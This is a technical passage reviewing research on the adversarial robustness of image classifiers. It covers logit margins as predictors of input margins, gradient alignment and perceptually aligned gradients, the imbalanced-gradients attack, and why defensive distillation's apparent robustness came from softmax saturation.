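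For the first half of the proof, take the non-robust image $x_0$ with the largest input margin and set $\lambda = d_{out}(x_0)$. Any image in the set is non-robust exactly when its input margin is no larger than that of $x_0$. By margin consistency, this happens exactly when its logit margin is no larger than $\lambda$. (If no image is non-robust, any $\lambda$ below the smallest logit margin will do.)

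For the converse, suppose the model isn't margin-consistent. Leaving aside exact ties in the input margin, two images must be in the wrong order, with $d_{out}(x_1) \leq d_{out}(x_2)$ but $d_{in}(x_1) > d_{in}(x_2)$. If the budget is $d_{in}(x_2)$, then $x_2$ is non-robust and $x_1$ is robust. Any threshold high enough to flag $x_2$ also flags $x_1$, so no threshold separates them.

The theorem nearly restates the definition, and no real network is perfectly margin-consistent. But it explains why a rank correlation between the two margins is the right thing to measure. Finding $\lambda$ still requires attacking a sample of images.

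Smoothness of the logit margin does not guarantee margin consistency. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Ld$. If the logit margin is Lipschitz, then $d_{out}(x) \leq L\,d_{in}(x)$, because the logit margin is zero at the boundary. This guarantees that an image is at least $d_{out}(x)/L$ from the boundary, but not that images with larger logit margins are farther from it. With $L = 10$, for example, images at distances of 0.02 and 0.05 can have logit margins of at most 0.2 and 0.5. Logit margins of 0.15 and 0.1 satisfy these bounds but put the images in the wrong order.

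Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a different reason why margin consistency might hold. If the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary, then the nearest boundary point in input space corresponds to the nearest one in feature space, and the margins rise and fall together. In their data, an image's input margin correlates with the distance between its features and those of its nearest adversarial example, and that distance correlates with the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis but don't test it directly.

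### How well logit margins rank images

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement on 32 adversarially trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They took most of the models from RobustBench and trained the rest themselves. They estimated the input margins with FAB and set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

They compared the two orders with the Kendall rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.75 means the logit margin puts 87.5% of pairs in the right order.

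They also tested the logit margin as a detector of non-robust images, using two standard scores. The AUROC is the probability, expressed as a percentage, that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing scores 50. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the non-robust ones.

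| Models | Number | Kendall $\tau$ | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, without the two exceptions | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0 to 97.9 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4 to 98.0 | 12% to 30% |
| Exception: MMA, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 83% |
| Exception: Xu and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83% |
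| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95.6 to 99.0 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91.0 to 96.3 | 25% to 36% |

The last two rows come from tests outside the main 32 models. The budget was 0.5 for the $\ell_2$ test and 4/255 for the ImageNet test, which used only 1,000 images.

For 30 of the 32 models, then, the logit margin ranks images well. This is surprising because the margin ignores the gradients, and it suggests that gradient gaps in most adversarially trained models don't vary enough between images to change the ranking much. But catching 95% of the brittle images means also flagging between an eighth and a third of the robust ones. That may be acceptable if a flagged image only goes on to a full attack or a formal check, one of the uses Ngnawé and colleagues propose, but not if the system refuses to classify it.

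A good ranking also makes it possible to estimate robust accuracy by attacking fewer images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, chose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced the robust accuracy on them, and applied it to the whole test set. For the models with high correlations, the estimate was close to the robust accuracy on RobustBench. In most cases, 300 images were enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points.

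A model's robustness has little to do with how well its logit margins rank images. The CIFAR-100 model with the lowest robust accuracy, 19%, has a correlation of 0.83. Xu and co-authors' CIFAR-10 model has a correlation of 0.43, though its robust accuracy of 64% is one of the highest in the set.

### The two exceptions

Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to increase input margins directly. One is max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and co-authors published in 2020. The other is a 2023 method from Xu and co-authors, who used FAB during training to find the closest boundary point. With either model, a threshold that catches 95% of the non-robust images also flags more than 80% of the robust ones, so the detector is nearly useless at that threshold.

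The mismatch seems to arise mainly in the earlier layers, between the image and the features, rather than in the last layer. The feature margin corrects for unequal distances between the last layer's weight vectors, but using it raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other model. For the remaining models in the comparison, it changed the correlation by at most 0.03.

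Two MMA models are too few to identify what goes wrong in the $\ell_\infty$ one. MMA uses a different perturbation budget for each training image, and pushing the boundary away from each image separately could make the slopes uneven, so that the same logit gap corresponds to different distances at different images. But the $\ell_2$ version of MMA, one of the ten $\ell_2$ models in the table, has a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 95.9, so the method doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

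The features contain much of the information that the logit margin misses. For each exception, Ngnawé and colleagues took 5,000 training images, estimated their input margins, and trained a small five-layer network to predict the input margin from the features. They call its output a pseudo-margin. For the MMA model, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and the false-positive rate fell from 83% to 51%. For Xu and co-authors' model, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.62 and the false-positive rate fell from 83% to 33%. Xu and co-authors' model now does about as well at detection as the worst of the other 30 models, but the MMA model still does poorly. Once the network is trained, the pseudo-margin takes little more computation than the logit margin, but building the network requires thousands of attacks on each new model.

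All these correlations rely on FAB's distances, which are upper bounds on the input margins. If FAB overestimates the margin more for some images than for others, the true correlations could differ from the reported ones. Ngnawé and colleagues also note that the method needs attacks to succeed on enough images, so it cannot be used to check margin consistency on a model with masked gradients.

They measured only ordinary test images and left shifted data and specially crafted inputs for later work. They report that the adversarial examples FAB produced have logit margins well below the detection thresholds, so the detector would flag them. In their reproduction of standard adversarial training, for instance, 99% of these examples have logit margins below 0.06, while the threshold is 11.04. But FAB looks for the nearest adversarial example, which lies just across the boundary by design. An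 attacker with some perturbation budget left could push further into the wrong class and increase the logit margin there, and we can't tell from these results how often that would get past the detector.

Ngnawé and colleagues also raise a concern about long training. When training continues well after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class tend to collapse towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all the images in a class would have the same logit margin, so the margin couldn't be used to rank them. Real networks don't collapse completely, but nobody has yet measured how much of the ranking remains as they approach complete collapse.

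### Training methods that weight images by importance

If small logit margins mark the vulnerable images, focusing training on those images seems sensible. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) examined several methods that do this in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. GAIRAT gives more weight to training images that PGD can get misclassified in fewer steps. MAIL gives more weight to images where the correct class has only a small lead in probability after an attack. They also include MMA because it adapts the loss and the perturbation budget to each image.

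Almost all of these methods look better than plain adversarial training under PGD. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they look worse:

| Training method | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.0% |
| MAIL | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% |
| MMA | 37.2% |

To find out why, Kanai and colleagues plotted the logit margins of the training images after an attack. Plain adversarial training produced two peaks, one at small logit margins and one at large ones. The weighted methods produced a single sharp peak near zero. They had lowered the logit margins of the easy images, whose weights in the loss were now relatively small, without raising those of the difficult images.

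This is a plausible account of the failure, but the histograms alone can't establish it, because they compare raw logit margins between models. A model with half the logit margins and half the gradient gaps is equally robust. Kanai and colleagues recognise that sensitivity matters too, and they ran a second test that takes it into account. It counts the images for which

$$\min_{j \neq y}(z_y - z_j) < \epsilon\left(\|\nabla_x z_y\|_1 + \max_k \|\nabla_x z_k\|_1\right)$$

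The bracket is at least as large as the gradient gap to any competitor, so this condition flags every image whose linear distance estimate is below $\epsilon$, and usually others. Multiplying the logits by a constant scales both sides of the condition equally. On test data, the methods with the most flagged images also had the lowest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and most of the weighted methods had more flagged images than plain adversarial training. These results are better evidence than the histograms are that the weighted methods leave images with logit gaps too small for their gradient gaps.

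Their own method, SOVR, raises the smallest logit margins in each training batch by replacing cross-entropy for those images with a one-versus-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In a simplified setting where training moves the logits directly, they prove that this loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large as those from cross-entropy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they measured a factor of 1.87.

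The gain in robustness was much smaller. SOVR reached 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training. When Kanai and colleagues applied the new loss to a larger share of each batch, logit margins on the training images kept growing, but robust accuracy on the test images peaked at a share of 40% and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting, since the difference between training and test robustness also grew.

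### Logit margins in more recent work

Researchers still train for larger logit margins and use them as a warning sign. Most of the 2026 work tests a different kind of robustness from what the input margin measures.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) adds two penalties to cross-entropy. One is $\max(0, 1 - d)^2$, where $d$ is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, so it applies whenever the lead is below 1. The other penalises changes in the predicted probabilities when training adds mild noise or blur to the image. For one architecture, the method, MaCS, raised accuracy from 46.1% to 51.2% on CIFAR-10 images with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. Khazem reports no adversarial attack and says that adversarial robustness isn't the goal.

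A fixed target of 1 has the scale problem, since a network could meet it just by enlarging its logits. Khazem checked for this and found that the average logit margin rose by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, while the overall size of the logits rose by only 5%. Khazem also divides the logit margin by a measure of sensitivity and reports that this ratio more than doubled, from 0.47 to 1.03. The ratio resembles the linear distance estimate, but its sensitivity is an average over random noise. For a linear function of 3,072 pixel values, a random change typically has about 2% of the effect of the worst change of the same $\ell_2$ length, so the ratio is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. The paper also gives the same two logit margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for two different architectures, so at least one of its tables probably has an error.

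*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises errors and also correct predictions with small logit margins. The penalty is largest when the probability given to wrong answers repeatedly flows from the same correct classes to the same competitors. Because raw logit margins vary between models and tasks, the cutoff for a small margin is set for each model and task at the 25th percentile of the logit margins on held-out perturbed examples. This is a sensible way to handle the scale problem, but a percentile only picks out the smallest margins in a given model and doesn't show how close those examples are to the boundary.

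Most of their tests use language models that answer multiple-choice questions, with typos, distracting text or changed formatting. Worst-class accuracy under these changes improved in 16 of 18 comparisons. They also ran an adversarial attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 100 steps of PGD and a budget of only 1/255. The penalty lowered their measure of fragile predictions on all three image datasets but hardly affected accuracy under attack. On photographs of pets, average accuracy under PGD rose from 20.3% to at most 20.8%, and worst-class accuracy rose from zero to 0.3%. On a dataset of textures, worst-class accuracy was zero with or without the penalty. Evidently, a training method can improve a measure built on logit margins while adversarial robustness stays almost the same.

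Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply margin consistency to microscope slides of lung cancer in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*. They use the logit margin to identify brittle cases and give them more weight in training, much as the methods Kanai and colleagues examined do. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but describe them as agreement between the features and the logits, not between the logit margin and the input margin. Their main experiments measure accuracy, which reached 95.9% on their own 143 slides and 80.1% on a second dataset. To show that the slides with small logit margins are the ones the model would misclassify after a small change, they would need to estimate input margins, as Ngnawé and colleagues did.

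## The gradient gap: size and alignment of logit gradients

The gradient gap between two logits can be small either because the logits barely respond to the input or because they respond strongly but in almost the same way.

### Separating size from alignment

The law of cosines gave the $\ell_2$ gradient gap in terms of size and alignment. Rearranging it shows how much of the gap comes from the angle $\theta$ between the two gradients:

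$$\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_2^2 = \left(\|\nabla_x z_y\|_2 - \|\nabla_x z_j\|_2\right)^2 + 2\,\|\nabla_x z_y\|_2\,\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The first term is a mismatch in length, which alignment can't remove. In the three-class example, it accounts for 0.0375 of the squared gap of 0.05 between $y$ and $a$. Putting their gradients at a right angle would cut the distance from 4.47 to 0.78, but perfect alignment would raise it only to 5.16. Halving both gradients would double the original distance. Alignment matters even less when one gradient is much longer than the other. With lengths of 1 and 0.1, the gap is between 0.9 and 1.1 at every angle.

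This decomposition applies only to $\ell_2$ attacks. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the gradient gap is an $\ell_1$ norm, and with 3,072 input values that norm can be from 1 to about 55 times the $\ell_2$ norm, depending on how evenly the slopes are spread. Shafahi and colleagues plot cosines beside an $\ell_1$ gradient gap. The cosines help explain the gap, but two pairs of gradients with the same lengths and the same cosine can have different $\ell_1$ gaps.

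### Why one logit's gradient is not a robustness measure

As we saw, adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the classifier's decisions or gradient gaps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this function can have any gradient, so adding it can change any single logit's gradient to anything while leaving the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

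The cosine between two logit gradients, which measures their alignment, is nearly as arbitrary. Subtracting the same function from every logit can even reverse its sign. In the example, the average of $y$'s gradient (1, 0) and $a$'s gradient (0.8, 0.1) is (0.9, 0.05). Subtracting the linear function with those slopes from every logit changes the two gradients to (0.1, −0.05) and (−0.1, 0.05), which point in opposite directions. The cosine falls from 0.992 to −1, but the gradient gap is still 0.224 and the distance is still 4.47. The size and alignment of the gradients together produce a particular network's gradient gap, and they limit the attacker only through that gap.

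The same arbitrariness affects saliency maps, which plot a logit's input gradient to show which pixels a network relies on. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how to alter a network to change such explanations without changing its output probabilities. The paper notes that the problem extends to methods that use finite differences instead of gradients.

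Yet the saliency maps of ordinary trained networks often show recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they reflect what the network has implicitly learned about how images are distributed. If we treat $e^{z_j(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability of seeing image $x$ together with class $j$, softmax gives the probability of the class given the image. Adding the same function to every logit changes how likely the images are, but not the probabilities of the classes given an image. In this view, the gradient of $z_j$ points towards images that the network treats as more typical of class $j$.

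To test the idea, they trained CIFAR-100 networks to fit this implied distribution better or worse, then synthesised images by following the logit gradients. A separately trained classifier recognised 59% of the images from an ordinary network, 73% from the better-fitted one and 16% from the worse-fitted one. The highest rate, 80%, came from a network trained simply to have small gradients, which they couldn't explain. The test accuracy of the four networks varied much less, from 72% to 78%. Logit gradients can evidently look much more or less meaningful without a comparable change in how well the network classifies.

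### Alignment with the image

The saliency maps of adversarially trained networks tend to resemble the input image. For example, the outline of a dog may be visible in the gradient. Etmann and colleagues tried to explain this through image alignment, which compares a gradient with the image rather than with another gradient.

Their argument starts from a linear two-class model whose score is $w^\top x$ with no added constant, and whose decision is the sign of the score. The distance to the boundary is

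$$d_{in}(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. Robustness and alignment with the image are the same number here. For a general network they define the image alignment from the gradient of the predicted class $i$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla_x z_i|}{\|\nabla_x z_i\|_2}$$

Adding a constant to the score is enough to make the distance and the alignment differ. If $x = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the score, the distance to the boundary and the alignment are all 3. Subtracting 2 from the score reduces the distance to 1, but the alignment is still 3.

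With more than two classes, Etmann and colleagues replace $\nabla_x z_i$ with the difference between the logit gradients of the predicted class and the competitor with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient gap. They call the resulting measure the binarized alignment, $\alpha^\dagger(x)$, and prove that it equals the linear distance estimate whenever doubling the image doubles every logit, as in most ReLU networks without biases. These networks can be highly nonlinear, so the estimate can still differ from the input margin even where the theorem holds.

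Real networks do have biases, and these add a constant to each logit within each linear piece. Write $g$ for the gradient of the predicted class's logit, $v$ for the gradient difference and $\beta$ for the difference between the two constants. Their Theorem 2 says

$$\tilde{d}(x) \leq \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta|}{\|v\|_2} \leq \alpha(x) + \|x\|_2 \left\| \frac{v}{\|v\|_2} - \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \right\|_2 + \frac{|\beta|}{\|v\|_2}$$

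The term with $\beta$ comes from the biases. The middle term on the right comes from using one logit's gradient instead of the difference between two logits' gradients. The alignment is at most the length of the image, but this middle term can be up to twice that length.

If both extra terms are small, a large distance estimate requires a large image alignment. The reverse doesn't follow, because these are upper bounds. In the example with the added constant, the first bound is 3 + 2 = 5 and the true distance is 1. Adding $c\|x\|_2^2/2$ to every logit, where $c$ is a positive number, can even raise the alignment without changing the classifier's decisions or distances. This adds $cx$ to every gradient, so as $c$ grows, each logit's gradient turns towards the image and $\alpha(x)$ approaches its maximum. The binarized alignment doesn't change, because the added function cancels in the difference.

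Even the binarized version depends on how the images are stored. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value and adjusting the first layer to compensate doesn't alter the classifier, but it changes the gradient's inner product with the image. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On MNIST the background pixels are zero, so they contribute nothing to the inner product, even where the absence of ink distinguishes one digit from another.

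### What happens on MNIST and ImageNet

Etmann and colleagues then trained networks of varying robustness by penalising the squared norm of the loss gradient with different strengths. They trained 16 on MNIST and fine-tuned a pre-trained ImageNet network at seven penalty strengths. For each model, they ran three attacks on test images and compared the median distance each attack found with the median image alignment.

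On ImageNet the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness, while on MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off. For individual images, however, alignment had a strong positive correlation with the distance estimate on MNIST and no visible correlation with it in any of the ImageNet models. A well-aligned saliency map for one ImageNet photograph therefore doesn't indicate how hard that photograph is to attack.

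The ImageNet medians can rise together without any such link. The inner product between the image and the normalised gradient had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. Because $\alpha$ takes the absolute value, its median measures only how widely the inner products spread around zero. That spread grew as the models became more robust.

The terms of Theorem 2 help to explain the rest. On ImageNet, $\alpha^\dagger$ made up less than 55% of the first bound in the least robust models and almost 85% in the most robust. The share of the logit gap that comes from $x^\top v$ grew from about 40% to nearly 100%. (The paper's text gives these last two percentages for MNIST, but the figure caption places the rise on ImageNet.) The more robust ImageNet models therefore behaved more like the idealised model without biases, which strengthened the relation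 between the medians. On MNIST, $x^\top v$ accounted for nearly the whole logit gap until the median distance estimate reached about 2.4. Its share then dropped below half, at about the point where the alignment stopped rising.

So the relation holds to the extent that, near the image, the network behaves like one without biases. Etmann and colleagues used only one method to make networks robust, and note that others might give different results.

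### Do image-like gradients cause robustness?

Later work mostly studies a related property, perceptually aligned gradients. A classifier has them if changing an image along the gradient towards some class adds features that people associate with that class, such as whiskers for a cat. The gradient should therefore point towards the target class rather than along the image itself. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the property in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image. The property is thus not unique to adversarial training, but it could still be a side effect of robustness.

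Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained networks to have such gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. To the cross-entropy loss they added a penalty on the angle between each logit's gradient and a target direction. In the simplest versions the target for class $j$ is $r_j - x$, where $r_j$ is one arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all of them, or the nearest one to $x$. In the most elaborate version the targets come from a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise. These are their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10:

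| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
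| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training on gradient directions alone produced real robustness, and gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because AutoAttack is a strong test. A larger weight on the penalty made the gradients more recognisable and the classifier more robust. The method also raised the $\ell_\infty$ figure of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 43.5% to 45.8%. The comparison with plain adversarial training is less impressive, because Kanai and colleagues measured 48.0% for plain adversarial training on the same dataset, attack and $\ell_\infty$ budget, ten points more than the baseline here.

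It is harder to tell whether the robustness depends on how the gradients look. Suppose a network matched the targets $r_j - x$ exactly, in length as well as direction, with one fixed $r_j$ per class. Each logit would then be $-\|x - r_j\|_2^2/2$ plus a constant. The gradient difference between two classes would be $r_y - r_j$ at every image, so the logit gaps would be linear and the gradient gaps constant. The penalty fixes only the directions, and only at training images, but it pushes the network towards a very smooth classifier. That smoothness might account for the robustness regardless of how the gradients look. Separating the two explanations would require a control with targets that vary just as smoothly but are visually meaningless.

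Other attempts to train for image-like gradients have had mixed results. JARN-AT1 trains the loss gradient to resemble the image and adds one-step adversarial examples. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 67.2% under FGSM, 15.5% under 20 steps of PGD and 0.26% under AutoAttack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports 16.6% under AutoAttack for its own implementation. Both AutoAttack figures are far below those for ordinary adversarial training.

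Sarkar and colleagues' method trains a network's saliency maps to match those of a teacher network, then gradually restricts the maps to the most important half of the pixels. They report 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 90.6% on unperturbed images. They cite Etmann and colleagues' Theorem 2 as part of the motivation, but a larger alignment only raises the upper bound in that theorem, so the theorem wouldn't explain any robustness the method achieves.

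A common cause could explain much of this. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) assume that natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. They prove that, for very small random noise, a model's gradient lies along this surface to the same extent that the model is insensitive to noise pointing off it. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but sensitivity along the surface helps the model tell classes apart. Training therefore removes the off-surface sensitivity first, and the remaining gradient looks like a plausible change to an image.

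Their experiments fit this account. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods at many strengths and measured how closely the gradients resembled those of a diffusion model. The resemblance increased with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell, along with accuracy, once training began to remove sensitivity along the surface too. They measured robustness by the response to random noise rather than by accuracy under attack, so the peak can't be translated directly into input margins, but it is evidence against a one-to-one relation between robustness and resemblance. Robustness also depends on the gradient's size, since a long gradient in a meaningful direction still lets an attacker close the logit gap with a small change to the input.

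### When one gradient dominates the difference

If one logit's gradient is much longer than the other's, it almost entirely determines the direction of their difference. This is harmless in an exactly linear model, where the gradient difference gives an attacker the right direction whatever its components are. But real logits are nonlinear, and Ma and colleagues show that the dominant gradient can then lead an attack in the wrong direction, a problem they call imbalanced gradients.

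Their toy example has a single input value, starting at 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct class's logit quickly and the competitor's slowly, so the logit gap shrinks at first and the attack goes right. It ends at +2, where the correct class still leads. Moving left would have succeeded, because the competitor's logit overtakes the correct class's there. Following the competitor's gradient alone would have sent the attack left, but the correct class's larger gradient outweighed it.

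To get around this, Ma and colleagues built the Margin Decomposition attack. For its first 20 steps it follows only one of the two gradients, either raising the highest competitor's logit or lowering the correct class's, and alternates between them on successive restarts. For the remaining 80 steps it follows the difference as usual. They ran it on 17 published defences for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On six of them it lowered accuracy by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best of four earlier single attacks. The four with the largest drops appear below, with plain adversarial training for comparison:

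| Defence | PGD | Best of four earlier attacks | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 44.9% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 46.3% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

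The first four models all score well above plain adversarial training under PGD but below it under AutoAttack. Raising only the competitor's logit was a stronger attack on these four than following the full logit difference, but a weaker one on the model with plain adversarial training. For one image on the interpolation model, moving in the direction that should have lowered the correct class's logit barely changed the logit gap, while moving in the opposite direction sharply reduced it.

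The usual warning signs of gradient masking didn't appear. On all four defences, PGD beat the one-step attack and succeeded on every image when its budget was unlimited. A search of 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed on found no adversarial examples. Even running PGD for 400 steps from 100 starting points lowered the interpolation model's accuracy only from 72.5% to 70.7%. AutoAttack largely avoids the problem, partly because FAB begins its search outside the budget. An ensemble that included Margin Decomposition lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.4 points on any of the 17 models.

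Ma and colleagues also propose a measure of the imbalance, the gradient imbalance ratio. It uses only the input values where the two logits' slopes have the same sign and so partly cancel in the difference. It splits these values into two groups, those where the competitor's slope is larger and those where the correct class's is. It then adds up the absolute slopes of the difference in each group and divides the larger total by the smaller. Three of the defences with high ratios use label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing training labels with softer ones, and Ma and colleagues identify it as a cause of the imbalance. When they added label smoothing to an ordinary network, accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 10.9%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition stayed at zero.

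They caution that the ratio doesn't measure robustness. The MART defence has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training but is 11 points more accurate under their attack. The ratio also depends on the individual gradients, so adding a common function to every logit can change the ratio without changing the classifier. Such a function could also misdirect the first stage of Margin Decomposition, but it would not affect an attack that follows only the difference between logits.

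## The norm of the loss gradient and how confidence distorts it

FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the training loss. The norm of this gradient takes the least computation of any sensitivity measure, because one backward pass is enough for any number of classes. But the loss and its gradient both depend on the classifier's confidence as well as on how close the decision boundary is.

### How the loss gradient relates to the gradient gap

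As we saw, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients. This follows from writing the loss as $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the terms combine into

$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\right)$$

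With two classes the sum has one term, and the norm is the wrong class's probability times the gradient gap:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_q = p_j\,\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_q = \frac{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_q}{1 + e^{z_y - z_j}}$$

Take classes $y$ and $a$ from the three-class example and ignore $b$. The logit gap is 1, the $\ell_1$ gradient gap is 0.3 and $a$'s probability is 0.27, so the loss-gradient norm is 0.081. Rescaling the logits changes this norm a great deal, even though it doesn't move the boundary:

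| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap | Gradient gap | Loss-gradient norm | Distance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.00014 | 3.33 |

In the last row, the gradient gap is ten times larger than before, but the norm is small because the softmax has saturated and $a$'s probability has fallen to 0.00005. In the first row, the norm is small because the logits barely respond to the input. A tiny loss gradient can therefore come from an overconfident or underconfident classifier as well as from a robust one.

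For images that the classifier gets wrong, scaling up the logits increases the norm instead. If $a$ led $y$ by 1, the norm would be 0.22, and multiplying the logits by ten would raise it to 3.0. The average norm over a dataset therefore depends heavily on how many images the classifier gets wrong.

With more than two classes, the scale of the logits also determines which competitors the loss gradient reflects. In the full three-class example, the dangerous class $b$ has a probability of 3.5% but contributes 73% of the loss gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. After we multiply the logits by ten, $b$ contributes less than a ten-millionth of the norm.

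Using the loss as well as its gradient doesn't fix the measure. At a two-class tie the loss is $\log 2$, so we could estimate the distance as how far the image must move before the linearised loss reaches that value. For $y$ and $a$ this gives 4.7 instead of 3.33, and about 5,090 after the logits are multiplied by ten.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of mistaking saturation for robustness is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before computing the probabilities. Their method has four steps:

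1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

In "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks", Papernot et al. showed that for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the input gradients of the probabilities smaller. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, though they said that this needed further analysis. Their measurements seemed to agree. On CIFAR-10, the number of test images with an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000 after distillation, and they took this to mean that the network had become smoother.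 The success rate of their attack, JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, fell from 87.9% to 5.1%.

But during training, the network learns logits about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities after the division by 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature goes back to 1, nothing divides these large logits, so the network saturates as the two-class example did. Most of the gradients are then so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero.

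An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by $T$ in a private copy of the network. Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified JSMA in this way, with two other small changes, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. On distilled MNIST networks, the modified attack reached its chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time.

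Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image, also show how much distance distillation added. For the wrong class that was easiest to reach, the average $\ell_2$ distance rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. They say that distillation adds almost no value, which seems slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance doubled. But these increases are far smaller than the drop in gradients that Papernot and colleagues had reported, by factors of up to $10^{30}$. On MNIST, the average distance was almost uncorrelated with the training temperature (−0.05).

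Attacking the logits instead of the probabilities avoids saturation, but the original form of JSMA did this and still failed on distilled networks. It treats a change in any logit as equally important, so it won't alter a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes about 100 times larger.

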